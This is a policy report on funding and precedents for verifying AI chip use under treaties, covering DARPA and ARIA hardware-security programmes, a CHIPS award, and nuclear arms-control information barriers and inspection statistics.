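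Hardware is also expensive. At roughly $40,000 per GPU, including its share of a server, five accelerators would use up most of the $233,000 that Worcester and Massachusetts Amherst shared, and invasive tests can ruin the chips. Researchers can borrow hardware for less invasive experiments. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a single-author paper written through the MATS training programme, used an H200 and current sensors provided by Amodo Design. Amodo also runs Side Channel Cloud, a service that offers researchers GPUs already fitted with instruments. Researchers can't open or drill into a chip remotely, though, so that work would require something closer to a dedicated testbed.

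Grant sizes and deadlines probably also matter, though no laboratory appears to have said so publicly. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year with tuition and overheads, the shared grant would support one student for a little over two years, less than half of a typical American doctorate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) set a final deadline of 6 October, only weeks after the August workshop. The AViD organisers offered quick research grants with a deadline three weeks after their event. Quick grants suit someone with an idea and a free month, but a professor who wants to hire a student needs several years of funding.

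Publication incentives plausibly discourage university laboratories from testing governance enclosures, though this is harder to document. A successful attack on a product that millions of people use makes a strong paper. Governance enclosures have no users yet, so breaking one would interest fewer reviewers. If this is right, a funder could change the incentive by paying for the attack and allowing the laboratory to publish it.

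There is some evidence that people object to usage controls in general, but none that this has kept laboratories away. O'Gara and colleagues expect researchers to be sceptical of anything resembling the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for applications, includes a passage on protecting privacy and personal freedom, so funders expect the objection too. Security researchers who have spent their careers protecting users may dislike building a device that reports on them. A survey could test this and would cost far less than a prototype.

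The laboratories that did join mostly extended work they were already doing. Immler had designed an enclosure six years before the workshop. Tajik had co-written a 2022 paper on detecting tampering through a chip's electrical impedance, the principle behind *ChipletQuake*. A funder looking for more recruits could start with the groups that published the anti-tamper radio or the long-range GPU measurements, and offer each an AI server on which to try its method.

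## Government hardware-security research programmes

Governments have funded secure-chip research for much longer than donors have funded AI verification, and with far more money. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a five-year, $1.5 billion Electronics Resurgence Initiative, according to AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*. Chip security was only one part of the initiative, but its total budget was more than 350 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for FlexHEG projects in 2024.

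Most of this research protects a chip's owner from outsiders. The Pentagon wants to know that a foreign factory has not hidden a malicious circuit in a missile's chip, or that a hacker cannot take over a computer through a flaw in its processor. Under a treaty, the inspector needs protection from the chip's owner, who is the likely attacker. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem, but the programmes below have not.

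| Programme | Funder | Start | Purpose | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | DARPA | 2008 | Find changes in chips made or designed abroad | Factories and design suppliers |
| Trusted Integrated Chips | IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body | 2011 | Use foreign factories without revealing the whole design | Factories |
| SHIELD | DARPA | 2014 | Give each component an identity that is hard to forge | Counterfeiters |
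| SSITH | DARPA | 2017 | Processors that block common software attacks | Hackers |
| GAPS | DARPA | 2019 | Physical barriers between sensitive and ordinary data | Hackers |
| Digital Security by Design | British government and industry | 2019 | Processors that limit what each program can reach in memory | Hackers |
| AISS | DARPA | 2020 | Add defences automatically when engineers design a chip | Copiers, eavesdroppers and saboteurs |

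### Checking a chip that someone else made

TRUST is the programme most applicable to verifying AI agreements, because it was meant to detect tampering by the chip's maker. An inspector who takes a sample chip to a laboratory is in much the same position as a Pentagon buyer who distrusts the factory.

Overseas factories made most of the chips in complex American weapons, and the United States had no comprehensive programme to certify that the chips were free of malicious circuits. Dean Collins of DARPA described the agency's response, a research programme, in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008). DARPA had by then awarded first-phase contracts to three vendors (Defense One, *Building trust into integrated circuits*, 2008). The programme had three one-year phases, and in each phase contractors had to examine more transistors in less time with fewer mistakes.

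One task dealt with design. Commercial design tools check that a chip does everything in its specification but generally do not check whether it does anything else. Collins suggested comparing the results from different vendors' tools. Rival governments could do this with FlexHEG's guarantee processor, each using tools its own experts trust.

A second task was to compare a finished chip with its design. Contractors took one chip apart layer by layer, imaged it, and tried to reconstruct the circuit. They also had to develop ways to measure other chips without damaging them, for example with X-rays. Collins worried about the amount of work needed for chips with nine or more layers and features of 90 nanometres or less. Today's AI accelerators have far smaller features and, as Baker and colleagues note, up to 100 layers.

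The method suits small devices better than accelerators because imaging time grows with chip area. As a rough calculation, suppose an electron microscope records 100 million points a second and each point is 5 nanometres across. An accelerator of 820 square millimetres has about 33 trillion points per layer, so one microscope would need almost four days per layer and about a year for 100 layers. A guarantee processor of 10 square millimetres would take less than five days for the same number of layers. Both totals are overestimates, because the upper layers of a chip are coarser and need less detail. The inspector would also have the guarantee processor's published design to compare with the images.

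The scoring method from DARPA's TRUST programme would transfer almost unchanged to verification devices for AI. According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, contractors had to find any change in a chip, malicious or not. This suits an inspector, who cannot know in advance what a rival's back door looks like. DARPA judged each method by its probability of detecting a change and its probability of a false alarm. A team from Johns Hopkins University scored the results, a University of Southern California institute made a common set of test chips, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led a "red team" of attackers. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, by Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, extended the scoring from finished chips to the design process and to FPGAs. Nobody has yet set up separate teams to build, attack and measure verification devices for AI.

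A treaty would need a different balance between detection and false alarms. Suppose a test detects 90% of altered chips and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. An inspector who tests 100 chips from a batch in which 2% are altered has an 84% chance of catching at least one altered chip, but should also expect about one false alarm. A Pentagon buyer can throw away a flagged chip, but a treaty inspector who reported one would be accusing another government of cheating, so a second, independent test would have to confirm each alarm first.

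### Hiding the design from the factory

After the government's own chip plant at Fort Meade closed, agencies relied on "trusted foundries" that could not supply everything they needed, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013). In 2011 IARPA announced the Trusted Integrated Chips programme to develop split manufacturing. An advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, then a trusted factory, which can use older equipment, adds the upper layers. The untrusted factory sees millions of transistors without most of the connections between them, so it has difficulty stealing the design or choosing where to put a malicious circuit.

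Split manufacturing would help much less under a treaty, because the protection depends on keeping the design secret from the factory. If the guarantee processor's design is public, a factory can look up which transistors matter. The two governments would also have to agree on which factory adds the upper layers, and that factory could tamper with them.

FPGAs offer a better way to keep the factory from knowing which part of a chip to sabotage. The factory makes a general-purpose chip, and the buyer loads the circuit afterwards. Inspectors could publish the circuit but put it in a random place on each chip.

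Collins's third task set out what this would require. Someone would need to confirm, without relying on the FPGA's vendor, that:

- the configuration file contains the specified functions and nothing else
- the chip has loaded that file correctly
- nobody has changed it afterwards
- this is the particular chip it is supposed to be

Measured boot and remote attestation address the middle two points on today's AI hardware, but only for someone who trusts the manufacturer's key. Collins also warned that FPGAs may contain functions that the vendor does not disclose to ordinary users. A government that distrusts the vendor would still have to examine the chip, but one examination would cover every device that uses that chip model.

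### An identity tag for less than a cent

DARPA started its SHIELD programme to address counterfeit parts. DARPA (2014) counted more than a million suspect components in known supply-chain incidents over two years. The programme's contractors, Northrop Grumman and SRI International, developed a "dielet", a chip a tenth of a millimetre square that a manufacturer can put inside the package of an ordinary chip. It contains about 100,000 transistors, and AFCEA puts its cost at less than one cent, compared with at least 25 cents for earlier security devices.

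Kane, Braun and colleagues, in *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, describe SRI's version. The manufacturer gives each dielet a secret 256-bit key and enrols it with a remote server. To check a component:

1. The user holds a wand-like reader close to it. Radio waves from the reader power the dielet, which has no battery.
2. The dielet identifies itself, and the reader passes the identity to the server over the internet.
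3. The server sends back a challenge, which the dielet encrypts with its secret key.
4. The server compares the answer with the one it expects.

The whole exchange takes one or two seconds. SRI demonstrated it on an FPGA in a commercial package. The dielet also has sensors for heat and X-rays. AFCEA quotes the programme's manager, Serge Leef, as saying that if someone tries to remove a dielet, it will either destroy itself or record the attempt. SHIELD reached technology readiness level 6, the lower of the two levels at which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its FlexHEG grantees to finish.

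Dielets could improve the step in Shavit's inspection scheme where inspectors check each chip's serial number, because a dielet's key is harder to copy than a printed number. Reading the dielets of 100,000 accelerators at two seconds each would take about 56 hours, and the dielets would cost under $1,000. Inspectors could also supply the keys themselves, which they cannot do with the key Nvidia builds into its chips.

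The server stores the same secret keys as the dielets, so whoever controls it could forge any of them. Each government would therefore want its own dielet in the package and its own server. The reader must also come very close to the dielet, but a data-centre accelerator usually sits under a metal cooling plate, so the package would need a spot the reader can reach. Chips already sold would need a dielet attached from outside.

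DARPA aimed to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable, according to its page *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*. That is a sensible standard for criminals who recycle old parts, but a state hiding accelerators worth tens of thousands of dollars each would spend far more on forging a dielet and wouldn't need to make a profit. A red team would have to measure the cost of an attack again using a state laboratory's equipment. Even an unforgeable dielet shows only which package is present, not what the accelerator inside has been computing.

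### Defences inside the processor

DARPA followed SHIELD with AISS, which aimed to make security a routine part of chip design. According to AIwire's *DARPA Moves to Secure Chip Designs* (2020), engineers often leave out defences because of cost, complexity and a lack of suitable tools. AISS set out to automate the process of adding them, so that designers could choose how much speed, power and chip area to give up for protection. The planned four-year programme covered four kinds of attack: tampering in the supply chain, reverse engineering, malicious circuits, and side channels, where an attacker learns secrets from a chip's emissions.

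Such tools could shorten the work of adding a guarantee processor to new accelerators, which Petrie and Aarne expected to take one to four years. Accelerator designers would still have to want to include the processor. Defences against side channels might hinder an inspector who relies on power sensors, but probably not by much, since they usually protect small circuits that handle keys, while the power classifiers measure an entire accelerator drawing hundreds of watts.

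SSITH and Britain's Digital Security by Design programme dealt with flaws in software. Many attacks exploit programs that read or write outside the block of memory they should use. CHERI, an architecture from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, prevents this in the processor. Ordinary programs refer to memory by a numerical address, and CHERI attaches limits and permissions to that address. If a program has permission for 1,000 bytes starting at address 5,000 and tries to read address 6,200, the processor blocks the read. A hidden bit marks each genuine reference so that programs cannot forge them. Digital Security by Design put £70 million of public money, along with industry funding, into bringing CHERI to market, and in 2022 Arm released Morello, a prototype processor board that uses it.

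CHERI would be useful inside the inspector's own equipment, although it cannot stop an owner who drills into a chip or disturbs its voltage. In Cankaya's network tap, the inspector's hash processor reads data chosen by the operator, who might craft a packet that exploits a software flaw and makes the processor report false fingerprints. CHERI was designed to stop this sort of attack, and using it here requires no trust in the operator.

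GAPS could be useful in the same place. DARPA wanted GAPS hardware to enforce rules about which data may pass between two systems, even if a hacker controls the software on one side. A tap needs such a barrier in both directions, because the operator wants only hashes to leave and the inspector wants nobody to change them. The owner of a GAPS system writes its rules, but both governments would have to agree on the tap's rules and be able to examine the barrier.

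SSITH also offers a model for testing. In 2020 DARPA opened the programme's experimental processors to a public bug bounty, in which several hundred security researchers tried to break in for cash rewards. They found ten valid vulnerabilities, which the designers could then study and fix. The researchers worked remotely on copies of the processors running on FPGAs in the cloud. This approach is cheap and suits the software of a verification device, but a similar contest for the device's enclosure would be much more expensive, since every serious attempt might destroy one.

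### $34 million for finding malicious components

In July 2026 the US Department of Commerce announced letters of intent with seven companies for a total of $874 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, the law that subsidises American chipmaking. Most of the money is for faster or more efficient computing. OBSIDIA Semiconductors would receive up to $34 million, about 4% of the total, to develop non-invasive systems that identify counterfeit and malicious components in AI hardware and other advanced electronics. That maximum is more than eight times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's FlexHEG round. The department still has to do further checks before it approves any final awards.

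A non-invasive test would remove a major limit of the sampling method that Baker and colleagues propose. Suppose a factory has altered one accelerator in a thousand. An inspector must examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one altered accelerator. If each costs $30,000 and the examination destroys it, the inspection uses up $90 million of hardware. After a non-invasive test, the owner could put the chips back into service. Inspectors could also test them again after a repair, which would help with sealed servers that technicians have to open when a GPU fails.

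The announcement does not say how OBSIDIA's method works, how small a change it should detect or how often it may raise a false alarm. If the method needs a genuine chip for comparison, as *ChipletQuake* does, a government that distrusts the factory would again struggle to get one. Inspectors could combine the two methods by choosing reference chips at random and taking them apart, which would destroy only a few accelerators.

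The Department of Commerce will also take a minority stake in each company as a condition of the funding. That should not matter to an American cloud provider, but the other party to a treaty with the United States would want to build its own inspection machine or examine OBSIDIA's thoroughly, because the US government would partly own OBSIDIA.

The CHIPS research office is still inviting proposals for research, prototypes and commercial products that advance American microelectronics. A firm developing enclosures could try to qualify, but it would have to decide whether having the US government as a shareholder would make its product unacceptable for its intended use.

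### What ARIA funds now

Britain's ARIA, which commissioned the FlexHEG reports, has two large programmes on related subjects. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million effort to help AI agents deal with each other securely on behalf of their users. For example, a buyer's agent might need to check a claim by the seller's agent without revealing the buyer's private data.

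Track 3.2 of ARIA's programme, "Cyber-Physical Primitives", comes closest to checking how someone uses AI chips, though that is not one of the programme's aims. The track covers ways to confirm that a sensor reading is authentic or that a manufacturing process took place as claimed. It also includes adapting secure enclaves and tamper-resistant hardware to new uses, such as tamper-resistant sensors. ARIA expected to fund one research centre in this track with about £2 million to £3 million, and possibly smaller projects at £100,000 to £300,000 each.

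In its answers to *Scaling Trust* applicants, ARIA confirms that hardware-security research is in scope for the track. It also says that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. ARIA wants any new security component to help agents coordinate. An inventor of a tamper-resistant power meter would therefore do better to propose it as a way for two companies' agents to settle a dispute about electricity use. An inspector could later use the same meter, provided the project had tested it against tampering by the building's owner.

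The programme's terms suit verification in some ways. Teams must open-source the software they produce unless ARIA agrees to an exception, and ARIA aims to bring the technology to readiness level 7. Projects last up to 18 months, compared with the 12 months the Survival and Flourishing Fund allowed for prototypes, and ARIA may renew them.

Scaling Trust also brings money to at least one firm in the field, Amodo Design. ARIA is building the programme's test environment, the Arena, with Amodo, Andon Labs and BT6, and expects to open it in early 2027, according to its current *Scaling Trust* page. ARIA plans for the Arena to include a physical part with robots and sensors. The work should help pay for Amodo's engineers, but it takes time they could otherwise spend on verification devices.

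A separate ARIA call offered "opportunity seeds" in summer 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, each was worth up to £500,000, about ten awards were expected, and eligible fields included hardware and silicon security. Ideas that clearly fit within Scaling Trust were out of scope, so a tamper-resistant enclosure with no connection to AI agents would probably have had a better chance in this call.

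ARIA's other large programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and has moved towards software. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to a non-profit developing machine-learning methods with verifiable safety guarantees. It now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a central red team attacks the results. A guarantee processor or network tap would need software of this quality. An inspector could recheck the proofs without trusting whoever wrote the code, but the proofs would not cover attacks on the underlying hardware.

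### AI Forge

The newest American programme, AI Forge, involves the right institutions but covers different subjects. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's announcement of 1 June, describes a forum that a non-profit will run, where universities, AI companies and government agencies will fund and guide fast university-led projects.

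An accompanying report, DARPA's *AI Forge* guide for researchers, sets 15 challenges, five each on understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack. None concerns verifying how anyone uses computing power. The closest is the provenance challenge, which is to create a verifiable record of an AI system from training to deployment so that officials can answer "What exactly is running?" Suggested tools include cryptographic signatures and reproducible training procedures.

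Research on that challenge could improve certificates like AICert's, which tie a model to the procedure that produced it. But the user in DARPA's example is an official deciding whether to deploy a system, who can normally order the operator to cooperate. The challenge on containing AI agents does involve an untrusted party, and its description mentions statistical auditing because checking every action would be too slow. But that party is the agent, and the computer's operator is again on the defender's side.

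The omission is largely due to how the programme began. *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House document, had already called on DARPA to work on the same three areas with CAISI and the NSF. DARPA then chose the individual challenges with eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The companies had little reason to suggest research on monitoring their own data centres, and the agencies were mainly looking for AI they could use.

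Verification would otherwise fit DARPA's reasoning well, since AI Forge funds work that national security needs but companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff. The programme also offers university researchers frontier-scale computing power, though hardware-security laboratories would still need chips they can open. DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so it could add a sixteenth, on verification, without starting a new programme. Some policy researchers would prefer a separate DARPA programme for verification.

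## The nuclear weapons laboratories and arms-control verification

Under a treaty, the inspected country owns both the equipment and the building around it. Engineers at the nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on this problem for about thirty years. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore develop and maintain American nuclear weapons, and AWE does the same for Britain. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), also an American government laboratory, once led a team that worked out how to check the monitoring equipment at a Russian plutonium store. These laboratories know how to build an instrument that two distrustful governments can both accept, which chip engineers may not.

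Some inspections are fairly simple. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried a different number of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. A rough neutron measurement reveals little about a warhead's design, but a detailed measurement of its parts reveals a lot, and the laboratories had to solve that problem.

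### From radiation to one light

An information barrier lets the instrument measure everything but shows the inspector almost nothing. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, describe it as layers of hardware, software and procedure around the secret object and any electronics that handle secret data. Suppose a government declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead. With made-up quantities, the check would go roughly like this:

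1. The host's staff put the container in a shielded chamber. The shielding keeps signals in, and keeps out any signal that could disturb the detectors.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Each form, or isotope, of plutonium emits its own set of energies, so a computer inside the barrier can calculate the mixture. Here it finds 93% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240.
3. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive in bursts. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, so the rate of bursts gives the mass of that isotope, in this case 240 grams.
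4. The computer divides 240 grams by 6% to get the total mass of plutonium, 4 kilograms.
5. The computer compares these results with thresholds that both governments have agreed. Weapons-grade plutonium must contain at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and the total mass must be above 2 kilograms. The ratio here is 15.5, so the container passes both tests.
6. A one-way connection turns on a green light outside the barrier. If either test had failed, the light would be red.

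The inspector learns that the container holds more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it holds 4. The governments have to fix the thresholds in advance, because an inspector who could reset the mass threshold between measurements could halve the range of possible masses with each answer. Ten answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

According to a 2002 Los Alamos paper, *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a machine that handles secret data must not itself be secret, because both governments need its full design. For the same reason, MacArthur and colleagues want a machine that holds no secrets when the power is off. Sandia National Laboratories tested one such system, TRADS, at the Pantex warhead plant in Texas in 1999, according to its *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS)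 and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007). Sandia built TRADS for START III, a treaty that Washington and Moscow never concluded.

FlexHEG's training certificate is much like the green light, but its weak point is the measurement behind it. Plutonium emits the same radiation whoever owns it, whereas "training" describes what software does, and an operator can rewrite software until a classifier mislabels it. A count of operations is closer to a physical quantity, because computing takes time and electricity.

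### Certification and authentication

MacArthur and colleagues distinguish certification, in which the host satisfies itself that the machine will not leak secrets, from authentication, in which the inspector gains confidence that the light correctly indicates what is in the container.

Each of these is fairly easy to achieve alone, but they conflict. The shielding that protects the host's secrets also hides the electronics, so the host could have wired the light to turn green with no warhead present. To rule this out, the inspector would like to open the machine, test it and take it home. Before the measurement, the host worries that the inspector will hide a transmitter inside, and once the machine has measured a warhead, the host can't allow the inspection at all. Each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the machine in private.

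The design principles for both kinds of trust turn out to be almost identical. Both sides want simple modules, complete documentation and no "black boxes", meaning parts that only one of them understands. The real conflict is over access, and MacArthur and colleagues propose this way around it:

1. The two governments design the machine together.
2. The host examines and certifies several identical copies.
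3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes one or more others home to dismantle.
4. Both sides test the chosen copy together and then use it.

If there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three home to examine, a host that secretly alters one copy has a 10% chance that the inspector will use it. If the host alters two, its chance of cheating unnoticed rises to 13%, but the inspector has a 53% chance of finding an altered copy among the three taken home. Altering more than two lowers the host's chance. These figures assume that the inspector's laboratory can recognise any alteration and that nobody touches the chosen copy before the inspection. The second assumption is hard to guarantee in a building the host controls.

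The joint test in step 4 is also weaker than it sounds, because a realistic test needs several kilograms of the host's plutonium, and the host would probably know which sample was in the chamber. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed, so they leave out the case that designers of AI verification worry about most, a government that signs in bad faith.

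Random selection should work well for small verification devices, such as a network tap, because an inspector has time to dismantle a few. It would work badly for accelerators, which take far longer to examine. In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya distrusts any chip, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it made it domestically. In this design, each government uses its own processors to check the other's, and the only parts both must trust are simple analog ones.

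*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* instead describes a single machine divided between host and inspector. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it, and each side has its own electronics for receiving the result. This could suit a guarantee processor, since the operator would know that no foreign chip was handling its data. The inspector would still have to confirm that the operator's hardware ran the firmware faithfully.

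### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to put these ideas into practice. They wanted the IAEA to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout.

The three parties first had to decide how much to verify. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes four levels:

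| Level | What the IAEA would verify |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only material with no secret properties left |
| 2 | Secret forms of plutonium or uranium, without showing that they came from a warhead |
| 3 | That an item is a warhead or a particular warhead part |
| 4 | The whole process, starting when a warhead comes off its missile |

They chose level 2. Level 1 needed no new system, and level 3 would have required the IAEA to keep a reference measurement, or template, of real warheads. An AI treaty involves a similar choice between showing that a training run stayed under a limit and showing that the resulting model is not dangerous. Current devices are much closer to being able to show that a run stayed under a limit.

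The parties examined every measurement method they could find, and each would have revealed secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data. They settled on the gamma-ray and neutron measurements in the example above. A watchdog circuit would disable the machine if anyone opened it. Shea (2001) explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the country under inspection would have to manufacture the machine. The IAEA would receive reference samples of plutonium, some made to pass and some to fail, so that it could detect a machine that showed a green light for every sample. Shea still called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task.

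The project also needed a threshold for how much cheating mattered. Its working group never formally adopted one, but in practice it planned inspections to catch the diversion of about 1% of the monitored stock. If 1% of the items are false, an inspector who tests 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

That threshold would be far too loose for AI. In a country with a million chips as fast as an H100, 1% is 10,000 chips. By Shavit's figures, 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, three times the cap in the FlexHEG example. To catch a run of 10²⁵ operations on 314 chips, the inspector would have to test about 9,500 of the million.

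The planned monitoring of the conversion plants, where weapons plutonium would lose its secret properties, would transfer better to data centres. Inspectors would have checked everything that entered and left, and visited once a year to make sure no warhead parts were piling up and nobody had made a hidden exit. Treaty inspectors could track server racks through the doors of a data centre in much the same way. But a trained model can also leave through a fibre-optic cable, so they would need a network tap as well.

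By November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement. Then new governments in both countries lost interest, and in 2002 the parties closed the project and called it a success. In their final report, they concluded that no technical problem would stop the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. Research continued, and in 2009 scientists demonstrated AVNG, a Russian-built prototype that came out of it.

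The Trilateral Initiative showed that working devices do not guarantee an agreement. Shea blames the failure to reach one on the change of leaders, slow technical disputes, and a separate plutonium agreement that drew attention away. The governments lost little by waiting, because the plutonium stayed in storage. AI developers, however, would continue to train larger models while negotiators waited for a better moment, which is a reason to finish the devices beforehand.

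### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any. An information barrier between them therefore had to prevent the spread of weapons knowledge as well as protect British secrets.

AWE worked with several Norwegian institutes to design and build a barrier that reported its result as a red or green light. In Norway in 2009, they rehearsed dismantling a warhead, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and the British playing inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so nobody handled a real secret. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host can let inspectors into a sensitive site.

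The exercises gave both countries practical experience in the inspector's role. The host's safety and security rules restricted where inspectors could go and what they could carry, which made it hard for them to watch an item continuously. The project did not settle how an inspector could fully trust electronics that had been in the host's possession.

AI researchers could copy this approach cheaply. An open-weight model could stand in for a secret one, and two teams could take turns as operator and inspector in a small data centre. However, Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had a reason to cheat. A rehearsal for an AI treaty would need a team that is rewarded for cheating without being caught.

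### Detectors without secrets, and a processor from 1975

Researchers at Princeton looked for a measurement that would never produce secret data. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one in *Nature* in 2014, borrowing the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography. Their method compares a suspect warhead with one the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile.

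A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and leaves a pattern on a set of detectors behind it. The pattern would reveal the design, so the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, the host loads that detector with 700 counts, bringing the total to about 1,000, the same as at every other position. The total at each detector varies randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces a flat result that doesn't reveal its design. If a fake lets 400 neutrons through, the detector shows about 1,100, revealing the fake.

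A cheating host could load a set of detectors with 600 counts to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which set goes behind the accepted warhead and which behind the suspect one. Half the time, the doctored set ends up behind the accepted warhead and shows a mismatch. After five rounds, a cheating host would escape detection about 3% of the time.

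Philippe and Glaser (2014) describe plans to build the system with detectors that contain no electronics. These detectors hold tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no processor where someone could hide a back door. In 2016 a Princeton team showed that the method worked on patterns of small metal cubes. Sandia later developed a variant called CONFIDANTE. Peter Marleau of Sandia told R&D World that the inspector can watch the measurement in real time and that no secret information needs to be loaded into the instrument.

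All of these methods need a genuine object for comparison, which works for warheads because they don't change from year to year. A data centre's workload has no fixed original, so the nearest equivalent is to rerun a declared job and compare the two results, as in Cankaya's network-tap design. The cryptographic proofs behind FlashProve achieve the same secrecy mathematically, but require 72 times the computation.

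The other academic approach still uses electronics, but very old ones. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Glaser built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II. Its roughly 3,500 transistors are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope. Its makers could not have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Buyers can also get the chips second-hand, so a government would find it hard to tamper with the ones that end up in an inspection.

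The 6502, a processor from 1975, is too slow for most of the work in a data centre. It would hash data at very roughly a kilobyte a second, while a 100-gigabit link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so an inspector would need more than 12 million of them for one link. But it could do some slower verification jobs, such as monitoring the seal on an enclosure, or recording and signing the two readings a second from the building power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated.

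### One object against millions of jobs

An inspector measures a warhead once, seals its container and checks the seal on later visits. Cankaya expects an AI verification system to screen millions of jobs a day, even if it samples only a small share of them. A system that checked a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise ten false alarms daily.

False alarms are easier to resolve for warheads than for computing jobs, because inspectors can measure the same warhead again. A computing job is over by the time anyone questions it, so the operator has to reproduce it from stored data. A failed check might come from cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flipped one bit in memory. Cankaya warns that a cheater could pass off real violations as malfunctions, and that an inspector who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The draft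 calls for agreed steps in which the operator reveals progressively more until the cause is clear, and for advice on designing them from specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

Reporting every job separately also weakens the information barrier, because a million lights carry far more information than one. If the system combined all of a day's checks into one light, the operator would reveal almost nothing, but the inspector couldn't tell from a red light which job had failed.

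Accounting methods from the IAEA have similar limits. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the agency's tools for use in AI governance. Krawec rated an itemised list of a data centre's hardware, the equivalent of the IAEA's inventory of nuclear material, low for feasibility because no international body has the power to demand one. A public database of news, patents and chip shipments rated high because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they show how much of the IAEA's work depends on legal authority that no AI inspector has.

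### Project Vela

IFP cites Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests, as a precedent for a DARPA programme on AI verification. ARPA, as DARPA was then known, began the work in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. The project also paid for about 120 seismic stations around the world.

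The satellites could detect explosions in space, but underground tests were harder to detect because a small one can look like an earthquake. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban in early 1963 differed only in how many inspections each country would accept per year. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven. They could not agree, so the treaty left out underground tests. Early research did not settle that dispute, but it gave the United States a way to check much of what the treaty covered.

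Vela supports the case for paying for verification research before a treaty exists, but it is a weaker precedent for devices inside data centres. The United States had a military reason to detect Soviet tests with or without a treaty, and its satellites didn't need Soviet permission. The closest AI equivalent is intelligence work that finds large data centres from orbit or from their electricity use, which can show where the chips probably are but not what they are computing.

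### What the laboratories have published on AI

The weapons laboratories have shown little public sign of applying their experience to AI chips. Five web searches and one search of the main preprint server, covering Sandia, Livermore, Los Alamos and PNNL, found one paper by laboratory staff on verifying the use of AI computing power. The searches did not cover AWE or the laboratories' budgets, and classified work would not show up, so other work may exist.

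The one paper is by Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) but write in a personal capacity. They presented it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. The paper proposes tamper-resistant safeguards and a shared system for monitoring the computing power that countries use to develop military AI, but it does not include a design for a device. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the amount of computing power predicts danger better for weapons and battlefield planning than for AI in general, and they want researchers to test this.

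Restricting the rules to military AI would spare civilian companies, as Fujimoto and Benz intend. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, so inspectors would also have to check that civilian data centres were not secretly doing military work. Fujimoto and Benz concede that persuading the leading powers to open up their military AI looks impossible for now.

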